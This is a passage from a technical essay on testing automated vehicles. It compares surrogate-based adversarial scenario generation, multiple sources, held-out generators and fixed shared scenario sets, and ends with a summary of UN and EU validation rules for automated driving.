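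Borrowing probably works well here because highway crashes have much in common. A car that cuts in just ahead endangers almost any vehicle, while a slight sway endangers only one whose predictor overreacts to it. The method also leaves traffic natural wherever the surrogate faces no danger, so failures that the surrogate doesn't share occur at least as often in testing as on the road. But this offers little protection because crashes are so rare. If three quarters of the main vehicle's crashes had been failures that the surrogate didn't share, the 91,000 tests that the method needed on average would have had about a 1 percent chance of including one of those unshared crashes.

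Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, show that the method can fail. They simulated a vehicle overtaking two others and built the traffic around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested vehicle. The estimate never converged to the true crash rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the cautious surrogate stays safe in some states where the tested vehicle crashes, so the generator rarely produces those states. A surrogate less cautious than the tested vehicle would be less of a problem, because its extra crashes only waste tests.

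These studies vary the driving model as a whole, not the motion predictor. In their highway simulations, the other cars can accelerate, brake or change lanes but can't drift within a lane, so the estimated crash rates leave out any crashes that such drifting would cause.

### Retuning, several sources and held-out generators

The most direct remedy is to retune the scenarios for each vehicle. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles: An Adaptive Framework* (2020) updates the surrogate after every test to match the vehicle more closely, then picks the most informative next scenario. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that mixes real and virtual traffic, makes the surrounding cars more aggressive when the tested vehicle copes well. This approach suits the search for faults and requires only observing how the vehicle drives, without access to its predictor.

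Retuning is less suitable for ranking. Each vehicle faces different traffic, and a vehicle can look robust because the search against it got stuck.

Using several dissimilar sources takes less work, since the same scenes can be used to test every vehicle. In the invented example, suppose a second source shares the three vehicle failures that the first one misses and has three failures of its own. If the assessor draws 45 percent of the scenes from each source and 10 percent from natural traffic, about 50 tests are enough instead of 564,000. If the second source shares only two of those three failures, the number rises to about 188,000. Covering most of a vehicle's failures is therefore much less useful for estimating rates than covering all of them, although each additional kind of failure covered helps the assessor find faults.

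Yang and colleagues combined both remedies. They used three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. With equal weights on the three, the estimates for all three tested vehicles converged to the true rates. They then adjusted the weights to each vehicle:

| Tested vehicle | Natural traffic, tests | Equal weights, tests | Adjusted weights, tests | Tests spent on adjusting |
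|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as one surrogate | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million | 38,000 |
| Recalibrated version of that model | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 49,000 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million | 35,000 |

Most of the reduction in tests came from the generator, and adjusting the weights cut the remaining tests by 22 to 38 percent. The first vehicle was an easy case, because one surrogate was an exact copy of it. The adjustment also can't reveal a danger that all three surrogates miss, because every trial starts in a state that at least one of them classifies as dangerous. The proof that the method converges assumes that the surrogates together cover every state that is dangerous for the tested vehicle.

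Manufacturers can train on any scenarios they know, and the gains may be narrow. Retraining P3 on its own adversarial scenarios, for example, helped much less on scenarios tuned on other systems. An assessor can test how much of such an improvement is general with a held-out generator, one that the manufacturer has not seen before the test. This generator has to differ from the known ones in its source model as well as its scenes, or it will only repeat their test. It will still miss some failures, and it stops being held out once the manufacturer has studied the results.

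### The case for fixed shared sets

A fixed set of scenarios puts every vehicle in identical traffic, so an assessor can compare two vehicles scene by scene. Tests tailored to each vehicle don't allow this. If the tailoring makes traffic more aggressive for the better vehicle, the two could crash equally often even though one is safer.

Testing with a fixed set also takes less computation, because each finished scene needs only one run of the driving system, while a search like AdvSim's needs dozens. The manufacturer can rerun the same set after each software update, and an outside laboratory can check the result.

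A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't have to be built against a source model. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of natural driving so that they represent ordinary traffic and also cover high-risk situations. But recordings of human drivers may include few of the situations that are harmless for people and dangerous for a particular predictor.

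A fixed set of scenarios is probably better for comparing vehicles and for catching faults that return after an update, provided that the scenarios were not built against any of the vehicles being tested. It is a poor basis for concluding that a vehicle has no undiscovered weaknesses.

### What official rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, including a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. According to the United Nations' official notice of 30 July 2026, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

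The companion proposal for a global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing and a documented safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises two April 2026 proposals on choosing scenarios. In one, the European Commission explains that the scenarios for confirmatory tests depend on the system's function, operating conditions and safety case. In the other, the engineering body SAE proposes that assessors could point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request tests of them, and vary scenarios already tested. Both would fit the test to the system's documentation and test record, which is not the same as searching for traffic that misleads the system. They are negotiating proposals, so they don't establish what the draft regulation requires.

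*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already lists scenarios for fully automated vehicles and requires further ones to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The manufacturer must document how it generated them and provide evidence for its assumptions. It should not limit values such as speeds and distances to those already seen in databases. The approval authority then requests tests of specific points arising from its assessment, and may use scenarios beyond the regulation's test list.

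The manufacturer must also show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall target is a rate, so passing a set of adversarial scenarios can't demonstrate it unless the results are weighted by how likely each scenario is in natural traffic. Simulation can support the safety argument if the manufacturer validates it against physical tests, but it can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

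For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds something closer to a fixed shared set of test scenarios. In one basic test case, testers take the smallest object the system must detect and place it in the vehicle's path, for instance behind a curve or on a ramp. The manufacturer selects the cases that fit its parking system, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can request more scenarios.

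The 2022 regulation's provisions on generating additional scenarios and on the authority's checks neither mention nor rule out tuning scenarios to the system under test. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this tuning because it has full access to its own predictor. It must document its method, so the authority can at least find out whether the scenarios came from a search against the vehicle's own software or against another model.
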